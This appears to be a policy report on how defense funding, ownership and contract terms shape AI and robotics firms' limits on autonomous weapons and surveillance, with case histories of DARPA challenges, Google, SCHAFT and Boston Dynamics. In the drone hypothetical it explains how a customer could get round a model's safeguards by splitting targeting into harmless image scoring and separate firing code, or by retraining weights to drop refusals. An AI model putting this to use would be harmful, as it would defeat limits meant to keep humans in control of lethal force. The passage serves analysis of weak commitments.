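# How defense funding and ownership have shaped the safety commitments of commercial AI labs

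## How defense money reaches AI companies, and what the companies promise

The US military has paid for artificial intelligence research since the 1960s, when its agency for early-stage research, now called the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), began funding laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Walking robots, self-driving cars and voice assistants all came partly from that spending. Most of today's leading AI companies grew on private capital instead, and several began selling to the military only after building large civilian businesses.

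Many of these companies have made safety commitments, which are public statements of what they will not build or allow. The commitments discussed here mostly concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action after someone activates them, and domestic mass surveillance, which is the large-scale monitoring or profiling of people inside a country. A red line is a commitment to refuse a use regardless of the customer or the price.

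The companies making these promises have very different funding lineages, meaning the chains of funders, owners and founding projects through which they got their technology and staff. These lineages might affect how companies behave, with a firm built on money from the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) more willing to work on weapons than one built on civilian money. Whether that is true depends partly on how the money reaches the company and what it pays for.

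### Routes for the money

Research awards are the oldest route. The government uses a procurement contract to buy something for its own use. A grant supports work with a public purpose and leaves the recipient largely alone. A cooperative agreement is similar, but government staff take a substantial part in the work. DARPA's *Other Transactions Comprehensive Training* (2026) lists these instruments and the statutes behind them. The money often reaches a university or a small firm years before there is a product. The government usually keeps a license to use the resulting inventions, but it has no say in what the researchers do next.

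Prize competitions require even less of companies. The agency publishes a goal, entrants largely fund their own work, and only the winners receive money. The losers have no obligations, and they keep the teams they trained.

When the military buys a finished product, the company has often built it with investors' money, and the military is one of many customers. Companies normally sell commercial software under their standard terms, so a rule written for the general public can end up applying to soldiers. The Pentagon wants to buy more this way. The DARPA training material lists "Increased Commercial Preference" as a point of emphasis in the department's acquisition strategy, along with heavier use of "other transactions".

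Other transactions are agreements that are neither standard procurement contracts nor grants. The Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*, a guide for Pentagon buyers, describes one authority for research and another for prototypes, with follow-on production possible when the legal requirements are met. MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) notes that such agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchasing. They are still binding contracts, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on other transactions explains that the exemptions that make them flexible also remove various rules meant to promote transparency, accountability and competition. The two sides can therefore include or omit limits on use, and outsiders may struggle to learn which they did.

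OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed a prototype agreement with the Pentagon in June 2025. GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* describes the agreement as worth up to $200 million and covering both warfighting and office uses. The Pentagon legally committed just under $2 million of that at signing, Breaking Defense (2025) reported.

Intelligence agencies also invest. In 1999 the CIA set up In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit fund that takes small stakes in young companies whose products might be useful to them. One of these companies was Keyhole, a mapping firm that Google bought in 2004 and whose software became Google Earth. Google thereby inherited a product that intelligence money had helped fund, and inheritance is the last route. A company that has never signed a defense contract can still employ people whose doctorates DARPA paid for, or own a subsidiary that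 relied on Army grants in its early years.

These routes give the military very different amounts of leverage. Grants and prizes come early and can shape what a team works on and whom it hires, but they give the military almost no power over the company later. Purchases and other transaction agreements come late, when the military has the leverage of a large customer that can leave. A company that started with only civilian funding can therefore face more pressure from the Pentagon than one that DARPA funded early on.

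### Six forms of promise

A commitment's strength depends heavily on its form. One form is a safety stack, the set of technical layers that limit what a model does, such as training it to refuse certain requests, classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs, and monitoring of use. Another is an acquisition condition, a promise that a company's buyer makes to its founders as part of the sale.

| Form | Who can change it | Who can see a breach | Who can enforce it |
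|---|---|---|---|
| Public principles | The company, at any time | Staff on the project; the public if someone leaks | Rarely a court; staff and customers can protest or leave |
| Usage policy (the rules customers accept) | The company, or a negotiated contract that takes precedence | The company, if it can observe use | The company, by cutting off access |
| Contract clause | Both parties together | The parties, and sometimes auditors | Either party, by ending the contract or suing |
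| Safety stack | Whoever controls the model and the machines it runs on | Whoever holds the logs | The software itself, at the moment of the request |
| Acquisition condition | The buyer and the founders together, if it is in the sale agreement | The founders and senior managers | The founders, if they are willing to sue |
| Industry pledge | Each signatory, by quitting or reinterpreting it | Anyone, for products on open sale; almost nobody, for secret work | Other signatories, through criticism |

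Suppose an air force unit has a company's model under contract and wants to connect it to a fleet of armed drones. The model would watch the video, choose which vehicles to hit and send the choice to the drones, with nobody approving the strikes. The company has made all six forms of the promise not to allow this. Any of them might have kept the company from selling the model if its managers took the promise seriously, but the sale has happened and the unit is going ahead.

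The public principles forbid the plan but do nothing to stop it. An engineer who hears of the project can object, resign or call a reporter, but one without a security clearance will probably never hear of it. An industry pledge is even weaker, because the other signatories know even less about what happens on a military network and the unit can always turn to a company that did not sign.

A usage policy adds only one real power, which is that the company can close the account if it notices a violation. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the pattern of use may show up in its logs, but on a classified network the customer may hold the only logs. The policy may also no longer apply. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves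 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the contract contains that term and takes precedence over the vendor's general rules, the policy no longer forbids the drone plan.

A contract clause legally binds a military unit, but a claim for breach comes after the strike, and the usual remedy against the US government is money, not an order to stop. The clause's wording matters at least as much. "No autonomous weapons" is a complete ban, but adding "where law or department policy requires human control" limits the ban to cases where a law or policy does require it.

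The acquisition condition does little unless it prevents the military sale. Once the drones are flying, the buyer has already broken its promise, and the founders must decide whether to sue a company where they may now be executives with substantial stock.

Only the safety stack can stop the request without anyone choosing to enforce anything. If the model refuses or a classifier blocks the output, no target reaches the drones. But the unit could get around these safeguards by giving the model only an image-recognition task, scoring each vehicle for its resemblance to a missile launcher, and using a few lines of ordinary code to fire at the one with the highest score. A customer who has a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which determine how the model behaves) can also retrain it to stop refusing.

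Federal policy has also begun to work against this form. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, agencies must ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that the military depends on, or materially modify it without government knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* interprets this as barring a vendor from withdrawing a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns. The memorandum is less clear about refusals that the company trained into the model before delivery. "Prevent use of" could cover them, but the clause seems aimed mainly at interference after delivery.

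### Directive 3000.09

Several companies have tied their limits on weapons to existing law and policy, so those limits depend on what the policy allows. The main policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which replaced a 2012 version on January 25, 2023. Its central requirement is that weapon systems be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

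The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on lethal autonomous weapons states, contrary to a number of news reports, that US policy does not prohibit developing or using them. The primer quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" "a flexible term", whose meaning can differ by weapon, type of warfare and even function within one weapon. A commander can exercise judgment without controlling each shot, by deciding how, when, where and why to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets.

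The directive does require a review of autonomous weapon systems, which it defines as those that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Three senior officials must approve such a system before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The system needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, the officials check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request more input. Some systems are exempt from the senior review, including supervised defenses that protect a base or crewed ship by shooting at incoming materiel, such as missiles. The deputy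 secretary of defense can also waive the review in "cases of urgent military need".

The drone plan would need both approvals and could get them. Small changes to the plan can change its category. If an officer picks a particular column of tanks and the AI model only sets the order of attack, the system is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, because a human chose a "specific target group". If the officer tells the drones to hit any tank of a given type, the system is autonomous again, because the glossary excludes general types of target from that phrase. If the AI model only drafts target lists for human planners, it may not count as a weapon system, and then the directive does not apply.

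This last gap has drawn attention in Congress, where the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, goes further and treats the chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026) discusses the disagreement over how to define autonomous weapons in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Because of this disagreement, a company and its customer can sign the same sentence and mean different things by it.

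The directive is also a weak basis for a promise, because the Pentagon can rewrite it. The White House memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by early September 2026, and a review every year after that. The department has said little publicly about which weapons go through review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress gets more information. The law requires that the defense committees receive notice of changes to the directive and, through 2029, an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress must also be told of any waiver. The directive does not cover other agencies. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US policy on autonomous weapons flawed* points out that it does not bind the CIA, which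 has played an active part in drone strikes abroad.

### Why a promise might hold or fail

A company's first funder may have a lasting influence on its values. The funder picks the problems, which attract a certain kind of engineer, and those engineers hire people like themselves, so the funder's outlook can persist after its funding ends. Scholars have looked for this kind of influence on people who receive funding, in AI and other fields. If early funding determines a company's commitments, companies with military origins should promise little about weapons, and companies with civilian origins should keep their promises under pressure. A civilian-funded company that gave up its limits for its first big defense contract would count against this view, as would a DARPA-funded company that adopted strict limits and kept them.

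Perhaps a new owner changes a company's values instead. The buyer may have a consumer brand to protect, be based in a country with different politics, or want Pentagon business for another division. Sales of companies are a fairly good test of this, because much of the staff and technology stays the same. If new owners do change the values, policy on military work should shift soon after a sale, and shift again if the next owner wants something else.

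Employees could be the main enforcers of a company's promises. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and expensive to replace, and a few hundred of them threatening to leave can cost a company more than a contract brings in. On this view, a promise holds as long as employees care about it, can find out when it is broken and could work elsewhere. Secrecy makes breaches harder to discover, so promises should fail more easily once a company moves onto classified networks, even if its employees' opinions have not changed.

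A company may weaken a promise that everyone inside it still believes in because its competitors have made concessions. Once one supplier agrees to the military's terms, a rival that refuses loses the revenue and prevents nothing, since the military will use another company's model in its drones. Managers can then tell themselves, not unreasonably, that they would do more good by taking the contract than by refusing it. If competition has this effect, companies with quite different origins would drop their limits one after another, each soon after a rival's deal.

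Finally, the state may override the company's decision. It can make broad permission a condition of sale, cancel contracts, or issue a supply-chain risk designation, a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security, which shuts it out of military systems. The Pentagon issued this designation against Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2026 after the company refused to drop two of its limits. This explanation is hard to separate from the one about competitors, because when a government demands the same terms from every supplier, each concession adds pressure on the companies still refusing. The two can be told apart when a company refuses after its rivals have conceded, and the government has to choose between buying elsewhere and punishing it.

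## The DARPA challenges and the companies that grew from them

DARPA's prize competitions, called challenges, are a good first test of whether an early funder has a lasting influence on a company. They launched the careers of many people who now build self-driving cars and robots, and DARPA asked for very little in return.

According to a DARPA (2006) report to Congress, the law that first let the agency award cash prizes required the winning work to have "the potential for application" to military missions. The winner did not have to pursue that application. DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules* for the first driving race, in 2004, let teams keep their patents, trade secrets and software rights, but DARPA did not promise them a government contract. Teams could not use classified data, and DARPA planned to publish their technical papers after the race.

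A team could win a DARPA challenge and take the prize money without agreeing to do any further work for the Army. Under an ordinary contract for a driverless truck, the Army would have set the payload, armor, radios and delivery date, paid for the work in stages and normally acquired some rights in the result. The bidders would mostly have been firms that wanted more Army orders afterwards. A group of academics whose car could cross a desert, but who didn't want to build trucks, would probably not have bid.

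DARPA's goals for its 2005 race included attracting participants "not previously associated with DoD programs or projects". The race was also cheap for the agency, which spent about $7.8 million on the event plus a $2 million prize, while more than 1,000 people on the 43 semifinalist teams contributed a good deal of their own time.

### The driving races

The races had an explicit military purpose. In the defense act for fiscal year 2001, Congress set a goal that a third of the military's operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, indicated in 2002 that the Pentagon would not meet that goal. In *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chris Urmson, who worked on Carnegie Mellon's vehicles and later on Google's, describes the challenges as the result.

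On March 13, 2004, DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to cover 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours with no one aboard and no remote control. None of the fifteen vehicles that tried won the prize. The best, from Carnegie Mellon, got about 7 miles before taking a hairpin turn too fast.

DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race 19 months later, over a 132-mile route chosen to resemble the conditions US forces faced overseas. 195 teams applied and 23 raced. Stanford's entry, a modified Volkswagen called Stanley, won the $2 million prize with a time of 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of the next vehicle. Four vehicles finished within the time limit, and a fifth, a huge truck called TerraMax, finished the next morning. All but one of the 23 went farther than the best vehicle of 2004.

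DARPA concluded that the contest had been "in large measure a software race", because every vehicle was mechanically capable of finishing. Stanford's team had worked on that assumption from the start, concentrating on software and fitting it to a car that anyone could buy. The results were probably easier to reuse in civilian cars than, say, a new armored chassis would have been.

The third race, the Urban Challenge, moved to city streets. In its announcement, DARPA (2006) described the task as "simulated military supply missions" and offered some teams up to $1 million each for development, in return for limited license rights to what they built with the money. Eleven teams received these awards and had to reach technical milestones to be paid, according to Lockheed Martin's *Philadelphia-Based Autonomous Car Finishes DARPA’s International Urban Challenge Competition* (2007). The awards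 were closer to contracts, but this kind of license lets the government use a technology while its makers can still sell it elsewhere.

In the DARPA Urban Challenge on November 3, 2007, 11 finalists from 89 applicants sent driverless cars around a former air force base in Victorville, California, among 30 cars with professional drivers. DARPA recorded that six finished. Stanford's car, Junior, crossed the line a minute before Carnegie Mellon's Boss, but the cars had started one by one, and officials spent the night counting each car's violations of California driving rules. Boss won the $2 million first prize. Junior won $1 million and Virginia Tech's Odin won $500,000, according to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007).

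### From the races to Waymo

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009, when few others had money for one. The recession had cut research budgets across the US car industry, and General Motors, Carnegie Mellon's main corporate sponsor, filed for bankruptcy that year. Google's co-founder Larry Page told Sebastian Thrun, a leader of the Stanford team, to build a "dream team". New Equipment Digest reported that Thrun's first hires had all taken part in the Urban Challenge. They included Urmson, Mike Montemerlo, who had led Stanford's software work in 2005, and Anthony Levandowski, who had built a self-driving motorcycle.

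Google credited the DARPA races when it announced its self-driving car project in *What we're driving at* (2010). By then eight of the roughly 15 people on the team had current or past ties to Carnegie Mellon, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010). Google's parent company, Alphabet, turned the project into a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016.

Google took technology as well as people from the challenges. Urmson lists high-resolution maps, machine learning and lidar (laser range-finding) among the themes that carried over to its cars. In 2005 Team DAD, a small entrant from the founders of the lidar maker Velodyne, raced with a spinning array of 64 sensors, and DARPA told Congress that the team was looking for military customers. Velodyne's sensor was one of the main technical advances of the 2007 race, and Google's first cars carried a revolving lidar on the roof,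 as Boss had.

These people mostly did not carry the military aim into their later work, and many of them had never shared it. Before the 2005 race, Thrun said in NOVA's *Cars That Drive Themselves* that he was "certainly not in it to build better ways of fighting wars", although he would be glad to save lives on the battlefield or anywhere else. He talked about traffic deaths, including that of a school friend. Six years later, when he was working for Google, his stated reasons had barely changed, and he told a conference audience the same story, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google’s Driverless Car project is personal for engineer Sebastian Thrun* (2011). William "Red" Whittaker, who led Carnegie Mellon's teams, later doubted that any team in the first race had entered for the military purpose.

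Whittaker's view was a little generous, because Oshkosh Truck, the owner of TerraMax, was already a military supplier. In January 2006 the company used technology from the Grand Challenge to demonstrate an unmanned version of an Army truck that carries ammunition, fuel, water and other supplies. Another firm planned to sell a smaller version of Carnegie Mellon's sensor mount for satellites and weapons.

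Some groups did both military and civilian work. Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) lists Boss under "Defense" on its website, but NREC's *Urban Challenge* gives safer and more accessible transportation as the reason for entering. Torc's *14 years after the DARPA Urban Challenge* traces the self-driving company to the Virginia Tech team, and Torc later joined a DARPA-funded team in another challenge. The races seem to have sped up whatever each team already wanted to do. They did not turn Thrun into a weapons maker or give Oshkosh a reason to stop selling to the Army.

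It is harder to tell whether Google's safety practices came from DARPA. To limit the physical risks, DARPA fitted the vehicles with wireless emergency stops, sent a crew behind each one to trigger them, and put teams through several rounds of testing before letting them race. In 2007 it also scored obedience to traffic law. Google was similarly careful. By October 2010 its cars had driven over 1,000 miles without human intervention and more than 140,000 with slight human help, so there were people ready to take over. Google's engineers may have learned this caution from DARPA, but they could also have reached it on their own, since any sensible person would want a driver in an experimental car on a public road.

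Safety in the DARPA challenges was about crashes. A vehicle that stops on command and obeys every traffic law can still be used to deliver ammunition. The teams got a lot of practice at making machines behave predictably without having to decide who should be allowed to buy them. When Google began buying robotics companies in 2013, it had no rule from the challenges to apply to military customers.

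### SCHAFT and the Robotics Challenge

The DARPA Robotics Challenge ran from 2012 to 2015 and had a humanitarian aim. The 2011 nuclear disaster at Fukushima had shown the need for machines that could enter places too dangerous for people. Teams had to build robots that could drive a utility vehicle, clear debris, climb a ladder and close valves while a human supervised from a distance over a poor connection. DARPA funded some teams, and others covered their own costs. Several teams used Atlas, a humanoid robot that Boston Dynamics built for the agency. DARPA intended to judge the contest partly by how much commercial investment in robotics it inspired, according to Robohub's *DARPA announces new challenges, teams and research goals for the DRC’s finale*.

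SCHAFT, a small Japanese company, won the trials in December 2013. DARPA recorded that it scored 27 points out of 32, against 20 for the runner-up, and won four of the eight tasks. The common account, in which its engineers escaped a ban on military research only for Google to pull them away from military money again, is mostly accurate but oversimplifies the ending.

The founders, Junichi Urata and Yuto Nakanishi, had worked on humanoid robots at the University of Tokyo for about a decade. IEEE Spectrum reported that they wanted to enter DARPA's contest but, as university researchers, could not take money from a military agency, so they resigned and founded a company. The magazine does not cite a written rule, but the account fits Japanese academic practice at the time. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, had declared in 1950 and 1967 that they should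 not do research for war or military purposes.

SCHAFT struggled to find Japanese investors and eventually raised money from a startup incubator and an investment firm. Google approached the company in mid-2013 and bought it before the trials. Soon after SCHAFT won, a rumor circulated that Google would pull the team out of the finals to avoid financial ties to the US military. Google declined to comment.

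In March 2014 SCHAFT moved to the self-funded track, giving up as much as $1 million from DARPA but staying in the competition, according to IEEE Spectrum's *SCHAFT Staying in DARPA Robotics Challenge, More Teams Joining DRC Finals*. By late June it had withdrawn from the finals. DARPA said SCHAFT wanted "to focus on the development of its first commercial product".

The same engineers, working on much the same technology, came under three different policies on military money in about two years. Their university barred it, their startup took part in the funded track, and Google, their new owner, turned it down. This fits the view that owners matter more than the original source of a technology's funding, but the evidence is limited. Google never publicly confirmed its motive, and a company that has just bought a promising robot has ordinary commercial reasons to keep it out of contests. A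 million dollars is also trivial to Google, so the refusal reveals little about how the company would treat a lucrative military contract.

DARPA lost little from the refusal. It offered up to $500,000 each to two teams that had just missed the cut and added a third, the self-funded KAIST team from South Korea. KAIST won the finals in June 2015, beating 22 other teams to the $2 million first prize. Alphabet shut SCHAFT down in 2018 as part of its broader retreat from robotics, according to *Google shuts down bipedal robot team Schaft* (2018).

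### The cyber challenges

DARPA also ran challenges on computer security, where it is much less clear what counts as military work. Seven computer systems competed in the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas in August 2016, looking for flaws in unfamiliar software without human help. Each had to patch its own copy while proving that it could exploit the flaws in its rivals' copies. Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize, and the second and third prizes were $1 million and $750,000.

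The agency returned to the subject in 2023 with the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, calls a spiritual successor to the first. DARPA ran it with ARPA-H, a health research agency. The new systems had to find and repair flaws in open-source software, the freely shared code that hospitals, banks and water utilities depend on. They did not attack each other. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, and DARPA awarded each finalist $2 million (DARPA, 2024). One of them was Shellphish, a group of academic hackers that had come third in 2016.

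DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems in the final found 54 (86%) of the 63 flaws the organizers had planted in real software, and patched 43 (68%). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11. An average task cost about $152. Some early coverage, including The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025), gave the share of planted flaws found as 77%, because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number. Team Atlanta, which included researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won $4 million. Trail of Bits won $3 million and Theori $1.5 million.

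For the final, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave technical support and $350,000 in credits for their models, or $50,000 per team. Microsoft gave Azure cloud credits for the semifinal and lent experts to the organizers. CyberScoop lists Microsoft among the companies that gave $350,000, but DARPA attributes that donation only to the other three.

These companies were donors, so the contest gave DARPA no financial hold over them. The credits for the final were worth about $1 million in total, compared with $22.5 million in prizes across the semifinal and final. The companies could closely observe how well their models found and fixed security flaws, and they became publicly associated with the Defense Department through a project few of their employees would object to. The department got help from companies that might have been reluctant to work on anything closer to combat.

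This work had a military sponsor, and it also has military uses. If one of the systems finds a flaw in a file-upload library that runs in both hospital records software and an army's logistics system, the patch protects both. But the search that led to the patch would be just as useful to an attacker, who would keep the flaw secret and use it against anyone still running the old version. DARPA made the contest defensive by rewarding patches and arranging to report the real flaws to the software's maintainers, but the ability to find flaws is not itself restricted to defense.

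The challenge set an awkward precedent for a company with a rule against military work. A company that had helped DARPA, even with something as benign as fixing hospital software, could no longer quite say that it did not work with the military. To allow this work, it had to distinguish between kinds of military use and decide which were harmful. OpenAI cited its cybersecurity work with DARPA in January 2024, when it dropped its blanket ban on military use. The challenge may have been a convenient example rather than a cause, since companies had strong commercial reasons to want government customers anyway. Still, it helped the case for the change by making a broad ban look like an obstacle to protecting the public.

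The challenge did not restrict what the tools could be used for. All seven finalists agreed to release their systems under licenses approved by the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. That definition forbids license terms that exclude a field of use, so the teams could not have barred military use. Someone who connects one of the systems to a commercial AI model still has to follow the provider's usage policy, but can avoid it by switching to a model with freely available weights.

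## Boston Dynamics under the military, Google, SoftBank and Hyundai

Boston Dynamics, which built the Atlas robots for DARPA's Robotics Challenge, got much of its early funding from the US military and has had three corporate owners since 2013. Some of its leaders stayed throughout, including Robert Playter, who had been there since its founding and became chief executive in 2019. The company now forbids customers to arm its robots, but it sells them to police forces and welcomes military buyers. The order in which it adopted these policies gives some idea of why it did so.

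### Walking robots for the Pentagon

Marc Raibert, an MIT professor, founded Boston Dynamics in 1992. In the 1980s he had pioneered one-legged hopping robots, as Scientific American recounts, and DARPA was among the sponsors of his research group, the Leg Laboratory. Playter told Worldcrunch that for its first ten years the company "mainly made simulation tools". It also advised Sony on consumer machines such as the Aibo robot dog, according to TechNewsWorld's *Google Buys Military Robot Maker Boston Dynamics*.

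In its second decade Boston Dynamics turned to robotics research, often under contract to DARPA. Its research robots included BigDog, Cheetah, PETMAN and Atlas, none of which was a weapon. BigDog was a four-legged robot for carrying soldiers' equipment over snow, ice and rubble. Cheetah ran at 28 miles per hour. PETMAN was a walking, sweating mannequin the Army wanted for testing chemical protection suits. Atlas, a humanoid for disaster work, drew on PETMAN's design.

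The Legged Squad Support System (LS3), a robotic pack mule designed to follow a squad on foot and carry its gear, came closest to military service. In 2010 DARPA and the Marine Corps awarded Boston Dynamics $32 million over 30 months for a prototype. DARPA added $10 million in 2013 for a version with a quieter power supply and better protection against small arms fire, according to Washington Technology's *Boston Dynamics wins $10M contract to develop new walking robot* (2013). *Meeting LS3*, a Marine Corps article by Dietz (2014), gives the cost as $2 million, but that may refer to a single machine.

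Five Marines field-tested LS3 in Hawaii in July 2014, but the Marine Corps had shelved it by the end of 2015, mainly because it was too noisy. A spokesman for the Marines' Warfighting Lab said in Fortune's *Google robots too noisy for war* (2015) that the Marines saw "a loud robot that's going to give away their position". LS3 was also hard to repair and to fit into a patrol, according to Space Daily's *US Marine Corps rules out robotic dog mule*. The same DARPA contract had produced the first Spot, which was smaller and quieter but could carry much less.

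Google had owned Boston Dynamics for two years by then, but it was the Marines who decided to stop. They did so because the robot did not suit them, and neither company had to refuse an order.

### Google and SoftBank

Google bought Boston Dynamics in December 2013, its eighth robotics purchase in about six months. It agreed to honor the existing military contracts, including one for $10.8 million to supply Atlas robots for DARPA's contest. But McCallion's *Google acquires veteran robotics firm Boston Dynamics* reports that a spokesperson told the New York Times Google would not become a military contractor in its own right.

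A spokesperson's remark to a newspaper is a weak commitment, because the company can drop it without editing a document. This one concerned only whose contracts Google would take. It did not limit what the Pentagon could do with robots it had already paid for, and the Marines went ahead with their trials of LS3 while Google owned Boston Dynamics.

Google's new policy against taking new military contracts was easy to keep because the engineers still had military work to finish under the old ones, and the Marines then lost interest in LS3. If the Marines had wanted to buy a few hundred, Google would have had to choose between the policy and a substantial business, and nobody knows which it would have chosen.

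Google's parent company, Alphabet, began looking for a buyer for Boston Dynamics in 2016 as it tried to get revenue from its experimental projects, according to Silicon UK's *Boston Dynamics Sold By SoftBank To Hyundai*. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, bought the robotics company in June 2017 for an undisclosed sum.

Under SoftBank, the company began selling robots. It leased a new version of Spot to selected customers from 2019 and opened sales in the US in June 2020, at $74,500 each. The robot could climb stairs, carry cameras and other sensors, and, with an optional arm, open doors. It was intended mostly for dull or dangerous work. The brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev used a Spot to inspect a brewery, and the Paris transit agency sent one into spaces under metro stations that its staff could not safely enter. By early 2023 the company had sold more than 1,000, Worldcrunch reported.

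Boston Dynamics introduced its ban on weapons when it took on these customers. Its early leases barred uses that would physically harm or intimidate people, and online buyers in 2020 had to agree not to arm the robot or intentionally use it as a weapon, according to an Associated Press report that CBS News carried. Seth Davis, who worked on Spot's applications, told Gizmodo Australia that the terms also ruled out "simulating harming people".

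The company gave a commercial explanation at the time. "The key goal for us is to make sure people trust robots," Michael Perry, its vice president for business development, said in an interview carried by NDTV. He said the company had turned down someone who wanted a Spot for a haunted house. Using the robot to scare visitors would be bad publicity for a company trying to put the same robot in breweries, even though it would not endanger anyone.

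### Spot's terms of sale

The December 11, 2025 version of Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) still forbids customers from intentionally using Spot "to harm or intimidate any person or animal", using it "as a weapon" or using it "to enable any weapon". Customers must also follow the company's published ethical principles.

Breaking these rules voids the warranty, which matters to a factory but does little to deter someone who wants to mount a rifle on the robot. The software license is a stronger tool, because the buyer owns the machine from delivery but only licenses the software that makes it walk. If the buyer uses Spot as a weapon, the license ends automatically and the company may disable some or all of the robot's functions.

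Boston Dynamics can also sue a customer who breaks the use rules. Normally neither side can claim indirect losses, such as lost business, from the other, but a customer who breaks the rules loses this protection. The company could then in principle claim for damage to its reputation, if it could prove the amount to a Massachusetts court. The customer must also cover legal claims from anyone they injure with the robot. Some of these clauses therefore protect the company from lawsuits as much as they protect people from harm.

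Boston Dynamics can act on a violation only if it finds out about it. The company may access data that the robot records, but the stated purposes are answering support requests and improving its products. A robot that its owner keeps offline may also never send that data or receive a command to shut down. A lease gives the company more control. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023), the company keeps ownership and can inspect the robot on ten days' written notice. It can also cancel the lease and repossess the robot before anyone is hurt if it has "credible information" that the customer intends to violate an important term.

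The wording leaves much room for military and police work. Suppose soldiers send a Spot into a building, see an armed man on its camera and shoot him through the wall. The robot arguably enabled a weapon, though it was not one and did not harm the man itself. A strict reading would forbid this use, while a looser one would forbid only physical or electronic links to a weapon, such as a gun mount or a targeting system. The ban on intimidation is equally unclear for police. An officer might send Spot to a barricaded suspect's door to look inside or to frighten the suspect into coming out, and whether this breaks the rule depends on the officer's intent.

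A military buyer might also reject Boston Dynamics' current terms. Under the White House memorandum of June 2026, agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on. If the Pentagon counts Spot as such a system, it would have to ask Boston Dynamics to give up its ability to disable the robot, which is the company's best tool for enforcing its terms.

### Paintballs, police and cadets

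In February 2021 MSCHF, a Brooklyn art collective, mounted a paintball gun on a Spot robot and let people take turns driving it around a gallery over the internet. Boston Dynamics said the art "fundamentally misrepresents Spot", in a statement quoted by Gizmodo Australia. The stunt clearly breached the terms as Davis describes them, since shooting paint at things is at least simulated harm, but it went ahead. Boston Dynamics could argue that it had the right to disable the robot, but doing so during a live show would probably have won MSCHF an even bigger audience.

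The New York police had a Spot at about the same time and returned it in April 2021 after a public outcry. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a member of Congress from the city, called it a "ground surveillance drone", and a city councilor compared it to the murderous robot dog in an episode of *Black Mirror*. The police had not armed it, and there is little sign that they broke the terms of the contract. Critics objected to surveillance and to the kind of policing the robot seemed to represent, which the ban on weapons did not address. Political pressure ended a use that the contract apparently allowed, but the department bought Spots again in 2023 under a new mayor.

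The current terms deal with police more directly, requiring US law enforcement customers to publish a policy before the first delivery on how they will use Spot. The policy must cover privacy, surveillance, civil rights and weaponization. Customers must also take a training course and review with the company how they plan to communicate with the public. The company does not promise to reject a bad policy, but publication gives local critics a standard to hold the police to.

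The French army's use of Spot in spring 2021 was closer to combat. Cadets at the Saint-Cyr military school used one to scout ahead during simulated urban fighting. One soldier said he had "died" in a round without the robot and survived when it went in first. Shark Robotics, a European distributor, had supplied the robot, and Perry said Boston Dynamics had not known about the exercise in advance. He considered keeping soldiers out of danger a valid use of robots, but said the company needed to understand this kind of deployment better before deciding whether it amounted to harming people.

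Boston Dynamics had put Spot on open sale without deciding whether to let infantry use it for scouting. It learned of the exercise only afterward, even though France is a friendly country and the cadets made little effort to hide what they were doing. The company would probably not find out if Spot were used in a secret operation.

### The 2022 pledge

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers promised in an open letter not to weaponize their general-purpose mobile robots, or the software that makes such robots work, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans when possible and to look into technical features that might reduce the risk of weaponization. The other signers were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree.

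The letter was aimed mainly at amateurs. The signatories blamed public concern on a few people's "makeshift efforts to weaponize commercially available robots", according to Gizmodo Australia. They added that they did not object to the existing technologies that governments use for defense and law enforcement. The pledge may not cover a robot that a company designs as a weapon and sells only to armies, since it is neither general-purpose nor widely available.

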